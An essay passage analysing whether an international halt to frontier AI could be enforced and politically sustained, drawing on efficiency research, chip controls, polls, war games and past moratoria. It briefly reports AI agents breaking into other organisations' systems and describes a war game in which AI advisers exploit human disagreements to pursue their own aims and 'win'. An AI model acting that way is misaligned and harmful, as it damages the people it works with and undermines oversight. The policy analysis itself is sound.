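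*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the lowest estimate, a gain of 2.1 times a year. Researchers trained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run, so most of that part might stop if runs stopped growing. The remaining 12% amounts to about 9% a year, and at that pace the margin would last more than 70 years. This is a best case for a halt, because the experiments covered only the first stage of training and nobody was trying to find methods suited to a cap.

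### What would slow the erosion

Past progress came from an industry that was growing very fast. The computing power used for the most demanding models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the staff of AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. A halt would end the growth in computing power and probably the growth in staff.

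*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing power for experiments as the only thing that drives better methods, and assumes that new ideas may get harder to find. If computing power stays fixed and methods become three times better in the first year of a halt, then in a simple version of this model they keep improving by the same amount each year. They would be 5 times better after two years and 21 times better after ten. If they instead tripled every year, they would be about 59,000 times better after ten. But the model leaves out researchers' ingenuity, and people short of computing power would look for ideas that needed less of it.

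The evidence on how much computing power such ideas require is less encouraging for a halt. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power behind the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16 H100s could do in 42 minutes.

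These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the computing power actually used was higher. Among innovations that needed substantial computing power, the amount grew about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, the typical one will need 10²⁴ operations by 2028. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Barnett still concludes that a cap alone is unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

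Training a large model on 16 chips is much harder than using them to invent a better method. At half their top speed, the chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations with 8-bit numbers, and four years with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. A small group hiding from inspectors is therefore more likely to produce a better method than a powerful model, at least until methods improve a great deal.

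That is why MIRI's draft restricts research, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. Under the draft, training runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar technique in the code would have evidence of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes similar reviews but concedes that they can't detect work in secret data centres.

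Inspectors would also have to make sure that AI models weren't doing the forbidden research. This is difficult because running a model takes few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all of them. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AIs did not obviously speed up such research much. Enforcement would be harder in a halt that began now, since agents trying to make models more capable could work in much the same way as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

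Nobody knows how well the restrictions would work. If they cut progress to a third of its usual pace on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain would become a 1.44-fold gain, and the margin would last 17 years. If the true yearly gain without restrictions were 16-fold, the same restrictions would make the margin last less than seven years.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under their proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but lack some of the operations that training requires.

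Some chips have a single model's weights built in. Taalas, a Canadian company that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, designs such chips and says they run faster and more cheaply than ordinary ones. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* warned that such a chip becomes useless when its model goes out of date. A halt would largely remove this drawback, because models would stop going out of date. But if people found a dangerous flaw in a model after its chips had left the factory, they couldn't correct the weights and might have to replace the hardware.

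Inspectors would register and monitor the old chips until there were enough inference-only ones, and governments would then phase the old chips out. Scientists could still use some of them in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that they declared and carried out openly. Alignment researchers would depend on these preserves, since many of their experiments involve retraining models.

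Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Their newspaper article, which Mint published in English, appeared in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Their argument relies on the small number of companies that supply chip factories. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

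The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other. It also needs a nearly complete count of existing chips. The authors think cheating would be hard because it would take so many chips. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and going well beyond that model would take more.

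That argument weakens as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, a cheater could repeat Astra's training with about 10,000 chips after two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after six. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. A ten-year pause would therefore need much slower progress in methods. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a cheater would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years.

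The plan to phase out training chips has a clear advantage over a cap that leaves them in place. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* proposes judging a pause by its breakout time, which is how long a country that broke the agreement would need to build a dangerous AI. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In the paper's model, breakout time shrinks during a pause if computing power keeps growing, which leaves other countries less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the decline in breakout time depends on few of them. Phasing out training chips would counter the decline, as would a provision in MIRI's draft that lets the executive council limit how many AI chips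 the world makes each year.

### Overhang

The chips and methods that would help a cheater would also help everyone else when the halt ended. This buildup, called overhang, was one of the main objections to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Critics expected companies to keep buying chips and collecting data and ideas during the pause, then train a much larger model than they would otherwise have tried next, so people would lose the chance to study the models in between.

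*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports on a search of several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for steady growth, then a pause, then a burst of growth back to the old trend. The search found no examples. One reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper anyway. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, though it applies less to a halt that also limits chips.

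The size of the jump when a halt ends depends on how much the supply of chips has grown and methods have improved in the meantime. Training runs normally grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so developers gain a factor of about 15 each year. Suppose a halt lasts five years, during which the world's stock of training chips doubles and methods improve by 1.5 times a year. When it ends, developers have about 15 times as much to work with as when it began, so they can make one normal year's progress at once. The halt has still delayed AI by about four years.

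Suppose a five-year halt forbids only large training runs, while chips and methods improve as before. When it ends, developers could try to make up all five years of progress, a factor of about 760,000, as fast as they could organise the training. They probably couldn't make up all of it, because companies that had sold no new models for five years would have invested less. At most, AI would catch up with where it would have been without a halt, but it might get there in months, leaving researchers little time to learn from each step.

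Data would be harder to restrict than chips, because people would keep using existing AIs during the halt, and records of that use could help train later ones.

Governments that ended a halt deliberately could raise the cap gradually, so that developers would use up the overhang slowly. They would lose that option if the agreement collapsed, because every country could then use its chips and methods immediately, and each would expect its rivals to do the same.

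## Whether political support would last

A halt could end even if inspectors did their job perfectly, because the voters and leaders who had wanted it could change their minds. Nobody has tried a halt, so the evidence consists of opinion polls, the behaviour of a few companies and some war games. This evidence gives a better idea of a halt's initial support than of how long that support would last.

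### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they would support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults. It found that 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. More than half of the supporters felt strongly. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed the idea, which may have raised support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds wanted one immediately, until safety is proven. Most of its respondents still expected someone to build superhuman AI.

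In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill's temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans.

In all three questions, the pause was temporary or would end once a condition was met. An open-ended stop to AI in general is much less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely.

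Support for a halt also depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no rules at all, 63% chose the ban. Voters might therefore prefer a halt to an unregulated race, but a few years later prefer a moderate-sounding plan to restart under safety standards.

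Opinions about China are just as sensitive to wording. Most people in the CBS survey said the United States must develop AI faster than China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended two days later. In that poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Many people evidently hold both opinions, and a politician who wanted to end a halt could appeal to their wish to develop AI faster than China.

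Polls found majorities for caution as early as 2023. That year, 72% of 1,001 Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a month later that 63% of 1,118 voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in 2026 isn't evidence that support declined.

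Attitudes toward AI itself have changed more. Gallup (2026) found that they improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in less than a year, to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that views worsened while people were using AI more. An equal swing in the other direction would leave a much narrower majority in favor of a halt.

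These answers are also weak evidence of lasting support, because respondents had not had to give anything up for a pause. Pollsters did not mention a delayed cure or a lost investment, or ask whether respondents would still want the pause after 20 years. The polls covered only Americans, whereas a halt would depend equally on China's leaders.

### How a halt that worked could lose support

Political support for a halt might fade if the halt succeeded, because there would be no visible disaster. Programmers repaired a date fault in old software before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. President Trump already calls warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only months after AI agents broke into another company's systems. After ten years without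 a disaster, many more people might agree with him.

Quiet years under a full halt would not be evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be, so people would be wrong to take them as reassurance. Under a slowdown like Plan A, quiet years would be real evidence, though weak, because people would be living with stronger AIs that had not yet done serious harm. The slowdown might therefore lose support for a better reason than the halt would.

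Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials of two hostile countries planned together every day, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The comparison is encouraging because it suggests that enemies can start to cooperate quickly. But without a common enemy, the alliance fell apart within a few years of Germany's defeat.

Opponents could also ask what the extra time had achieved. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Plan A whom Zvi quotes, asks what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. A government in the twelfth year of a halt would face the same question about its own research.

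**Changes of leader.** A new president could leave the agreement or just let it decay by withholding money from the inspectors. Suppose that each American presidential election brings in such a president with probability *q*. Then

chance that the halt survives *n* elections = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Length of halt | Elections | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
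| 20 years | 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 40 years | 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

The values of *q* are guesses, and the real risk would vary from one election to the next. At the same risk per election, a ten-year slowdown could last, but a halt meant to give a generation of enhanced researchers time to grow up would probably end early. Changes of leader in China would add to the risk.

Political support would be less likely to last if AI became a partisan issue. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast, but few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could bring backlash and polarisation without making anyone safer. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match its rules. Starting with a domestic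 law might also make the deal more durable, since a president can't repeal a statute alone.

**Firms with a lot to lose.** Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, and a halt would make some of that investment worthless. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. A halt might benefit everyone enormously, but no one could see the benefit, and one person's lobbying would do almost nothing to secure it. The 72% majority that favoured a slowdown in 2023 did not produce one. Jack Clark of Anthropic remarked at the time that popular and elite opinion seemed to have diverged.

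Job losses could strengthen or weaken support for a halt. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in general, so a wave of layoffs might at first increase support. But companies would keep installing existing AI during a halt, and Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. If people kept losing jobs despite the halt, its opponents could promise that stronger AI would at least bring economic growth.

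Plan A would rely on a dividend to maintain political support. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The payments would grow with the world's computing power, so voters might press the government to raise the limits on computing faster.

War would be a more sudden threat. Kokotajlo described to Lawfare how a conflict over Taiwan might end Plan A. The two governments would stop showing each other what their data centres were doing, each would assume the other was racing, and both would race. He guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, the race would therefore restart with AI research moving roughly ten times as fast.

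One government might leave the agreement because it believed the other was cheating, even if it was wrong. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that this fear could make Plan A unstable. A project with enough chips and banned methods might reach superintelligence within a week, he says, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. A full halt would give governments more time to check a suspicion, at least until methods improved, because a cheater would be further from superintelligence.

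The deal could also alarm one side even if both followed its rules on AI. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year under Plan A and China's by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. China's leaders might then decide that the deal was ruining them. In the scenario, governments limit growth to prevent this, so the two countries would have to agree on economic policy as well as AI.

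Some companies would profit from the rules. A firm licensed to run an existing model would no longer have to compete with better ones, so it would defend the halt. But customers who noticed rising prices might see a government-protected cartel. Kokotajlo points out that regulators are few, may lack expertise and may come under the companies' influence. He proposes publishing all AI research so that outsiders can tell if officials treat one company more harshly than another. A halt that kept dangerous research secret would lose that check.

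### What would hold it together

Over ten years, new incidents would probably remind people why they feared AI. Existing agents would stay in use, and 73% of Americans in an ABC News/Washington Post poll saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems. Each new break-in would keep the issue in the news, but its effect on support for the halt is less certain, because opponents could say that the halt had failed to prevent it or that defenders needed stronger AI. The evidence on how incidents affect opinion is also modest. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, a change no larger than the usual sampling error.

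The AI that a halt still allows would probably be a steadier source of support. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. A halt on MIRI's terms would suit many people in both groups, since it would leave them the AI they already use and stop only what comes next. Hospitals, software firms and makers of chips for running existing models would have built their businesses on the frozen technology, and a sudden race could make those businesses obsolete. Larsen, who prefers Plan A, concedes that a shutdown might be easier to sell to people who dislike technology, because Plan A automates much of the economy.

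Inspectors and diplomats would make a halt somewhat harder to abandon. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, and such people can often clear up a false alarm before it reaches a president. They would also know the most about any cheating, so they would be credible witnesses against a leader who tried to exaggerate it.

Fear would be the strongest source of political support for a halt, provided that the fear lasted. Kokotajlo notes that a country's own nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on it, whereas its own AIs might. He adds that a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator, which no one could easily do with a nuclear arsenal. Opposition parties and courts would therefore have their own reasons to keep a halt in place, even if they cared little about alignment. But people will fear superintelligence only if they believe it is possible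 and dangerous, and a successful halt would give them few reminders of that.

### Companies that paused, or promised to

AI laboratories did not take the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had made the pledge when the dangerous abilities it described were still some way off, and changed it as its models came closer to having them.

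OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in the summer of 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks. Both companies then resumed most of the work, and OpenAI began releasing its new model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, OpenAI paused much of its training again after another incident.

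This record is weak evidence about whether a treaty would last. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and a treaty is meant to remove that disadvantage. The summer pauses were also meant to last only until engineers had repaired particular safeguards, so resuming work was not a failure of will. And a chief executive can reverse a pause within hours, without consulting a legislature or another government.

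The dropped pledge is more relevant than the short pauses, because Anthropic's exception for competitors would appeal to governments too. A country that doubted others were complying would be in the same position as Anthropic in February and could use the same excuse.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging because the companies' stated plan had been to race. Those employees are unusually well placed to warn the public, but after years of a halt many would have moved to other jobs, and fewer people would remember first-hand what had frightened them.

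### What happened in the war games

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop games in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Larsen has said that the group tried out agreements of this sort in these games and that they often broke down, although some measures can make leaving harder. A critic asked him how they broke down, but he doesn't appear to have published an answer or the number of games, so people outside the group can't tell whether the players cheated, panicked or lost interest.

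One player's notes describe two games in some detail. In one, a competent American president who feared AI led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The agreement held, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's leaders feared AI, while the United States and its companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

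These two games are more informative about who can start an agreement than about how one ends. If they are right, it would be much harder to recover from the United States losing interest than from China losing interest, because China couldn't hold the other countries together alone.

The second game also suggested a way to lose support that has no equivalent in older treaties. Every important person came to rely on an AI adviser, and the AIs used disagreements between people to advance their own aims. The player wasn't sure real AIs would be so persuasive. The danger would be greater under Plan A, where officials would take advice from AIs as able as the best human experts while deciding whether to keep those AIs under control.

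Games like these are poor guides to decades of politics. A session lasts around six hours, and one participant wished that the results depended less on quick decisions by the person running the game. Players also know that nobody will lose a job or an election because of their choices. The facilitators of another game about an AI race have written up lessons from 43 sessions over four years. A similar record from Larsen's group, listing what players did just before each agreement failed, would be much more useful than his summary.

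### Whether a named endgame would help

Naming an endgame would help most with the public's fading sense of danger. If a government said it was waiting for a reliable test for scheming, for example, it could report progress toward one every year, and it would have an answer to Tabarrok's question. The reports would have to contain real results, because a programme that kept missing its milestones would give opponents better arguments than if the government had promised nothing.

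An endgame would also help a little when leaders changed, because a new president would inherit a task with a next step instead of an indefinite prohibition. Officials would find it harder to prolong the halt for their own sake if the public knew what it was meant to buy time for. An endgame would do almost nothing about war or suspicion, since a government that thought its rival was cheating would not wait for a research programme to finish.

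Companies would work toward whatever condition ended the halt. If it ended on a fixed date, they could keep their teams together and resume work that day, and each country would prepare to race in case the others did. If it ended when AI passed a test, companies would find it harder to plan, but they would press the test's judges to declare that AI had passed, and opponents of the halt would argue that no AI could ever pass it.

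Another weakness of tests agreed in advance is that people may not honour them, as Anthropic's change of policy illustrates. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests using such tests to start a slowdown rather than end one. The two sides in the AI debate would agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would oblige the sceptics to take a pause seriously. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. A government that wanted to end a halt early could just as easily reinterpret the conditions for ending it.

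The choice of endgame would also affect who supported the halt from the start. A promise to wait for genetically enhanced researchers would drive away people who oppose designing children. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem, because hardly anyone who wants regulation would object to waiting until a new department has staff and rules. That may partly explain why 68% of voters liked the bill.

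## How past moratoria in science and weapons testing ended

Scientists and governments have halted other kinds of dangerous work, and the records usually show who ended each halt and why. Polls and war games can only hint at how a halt to AI would end.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually copied the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that a modified strain might escape and spread. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, responded with a letter in *Science* titled "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974).

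The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The pause would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The committee wanted an international meeting early the next year, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to consider setting up a group to write guidelines. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

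Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They still couldn't say how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most of the work should go ahead, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

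The participants decided to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. The mildest experiments needed only lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the most dangerous needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which the participants thought could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They kept a few experiments on hold, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

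The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists called for in a July 1974 letter, lasted seven months. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. Within a decade of the letter, companies were selling human insulin made by modified bacteria.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

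Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). People around the world feared the fallout, especially after an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. President Eisenhower also disliked how the tests hurt his country's reputation, complaining that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

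The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping nuclear tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks. He would renew the halt each year if an inspection system was working and there was progress on wider arms control.

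All three governments rushed through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for some days afterwards. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but that he would continue the suspension for the time being.

The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets wanted a veto over the visits. New American data then suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about detection. The data turned out to be wrong, but they made the disagreement worse.

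No inspection system existed by the end of 1959, so Eisenhower's first condition for renewing the moratorium had not been met. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice before it did. According to the *Memorandum of Meeting* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Christian Herter privately considered continuing the halt from week to week. For its last 20 months, the moratorium therefore depended on each side's reluctance to end it first.

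In the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence agencies explained why the Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear tests. The Soviet military wanted tests, above all for missile defences, and workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. Early in 1961, Soviet leaders probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When that didn't happen, and the West also stood firm in the Berlin crisis, they went ahead. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and set off the first bomb two days later.

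President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, and atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, nearly all of them within 16 months. That is close to the number of atmospheric tests all three powers had held in the six years up to 1958. This looks like a burst after a pause, although the AI Impacts search for overhang found none. It was a burst of experiments, however, and is weaker evidence of how much the weapons improved.

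In the televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy promised never to offer another moratorium without inspections. He argued that the Soviets had used the talks as cover to prepare tests in secret, and that the United States couldn't protect itself by doing the same. Top scientists, he said, wouldn't spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories couldn't stay on standby until another country broke its word.

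The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. The Americans came down from 20 a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would go no higher than three. The Soviet government feared that visitors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of usable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The two leaders left underground tests out of the agreement. The treaty that they and Britain signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without inspections on the other's territory.

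According to the National Security Archive (2013), the treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years and some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine.

### American tests since 1992

The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium. After that, the government could hold up to 15 more tests, mainly to check safety and reliability, before a lasting ban in 1996. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and never held any of the 15 tests.

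He could do so because the laboratories had other work. Since 1993 they have run a programme called stockpile stewardship to maintain confidence in the weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes. Scientists inspect ageing warheads, replace worn parts, simulate explosions on supercomputers and study parts of the physics with lasers and other experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The programme costs billions of dollars a year. That money let the laboratories keep their scientists and budgets without testing, which solved the problem Kennedy had described and gave the people most likely to demand new tests a reason not to.

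Restraint on nuclear testing now depends more on habit than on law. Congress had provided that the US ban would lift if another country tested after September 1996, and several have, starting with India and Pakistan in 1998. A treaty against all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996, and by December 2025, 178 of its 187 signatories had ratified it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It has not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 particular countries, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

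In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that the United States would need at least 36 months to prepare an underground test. Fortune (2025) reported that within days the energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, and Russia warned that it would test if the United States did. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reported that officials from the Energy Department and from the weapons laboratories, which had pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy for more tests, planned to talk Trump out of explosive tests.

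Their reasons are partly national self-interest. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts said that new tests by everyone would let other countries catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests (Giacomo, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*), so its simulations have the most data behind them. In March 2026 a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept: US Still Assessing How to Test Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

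### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. American advisers asked the two teams to leave the details out of their papers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to give governments time to discuss them. The pause lasted a year, and both papers had appeared in full by June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers said that the discussion had served its purpose and went back to work wherever their governments allowed it. The US government finished its rules for funding the experiments a few weeks later.

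The next moratorium came from the White House. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. A consulting firm wrote a long analysis of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board spent more than a year on recommendations. Neither settled whether the experiments were worth the danger. The NIH still lifted the pause in December 2017, because the government now had a procedure for a panel to review each risky project before funding it. The panel later reviewed only a handful of projects.

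In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order that cut off federal money for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China and Iran. It also required agencies to suspend them at home and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the September deadline. Both American pauses applied only to research the government paid for, so a company or a foreign laboratory with its own money could carry on.

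### Commercial whaling

By the 1970s whalers had nearly wiped out several species. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose members set the world's catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to cut all commercial limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Many delegates thought too little was known about whale numbers to choose safe limits, so the halt was meant to give scientists time to learn more. The members promised to review it by 1990 and to consider setting new limits.

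In the early 1990s the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee produced a method for calculating catches that would be safe even if the population estimates were badly wrong. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but refused to use it until members had agreed on inspections, and those negotiations failed in the following decade. By then many members opposed killing whales at all, however plentiful the whales were. Lifting the whaling moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, so these members could keep it in place indefinitely.

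Some countries never fully stopped. Norway had formally objected in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan dropped its own objection under American pressure but kept catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2018 it proposed allowing limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the International Whaling Commission in mid-2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters, but no longer in the Antarctic.

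### How the endings compare

The table leaves out the 2025 restrictions on virus research, which are too recent to sort.

| Ending | What stopped | Planned length | Actual length | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules replaced it | Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months | The researchers themselves |
| Rules replaced it | H5N1 transmission experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | The researchers themselves |
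| Rules replaced it | US funding for risky virus research, 2014 | Until a new policy existed | 38 months | The US government |
| A party broke it | Nuclear tests by three powers, 1958 | One year | 34 months | The Soviet Union |
| A substitute kept it alive | US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | 34 years so far | Nobody yet |
| Permanent by default | Commercial whaling, 1985–86 season | Review by 1990 | About 40 years so far | Nobody, though Japan left |

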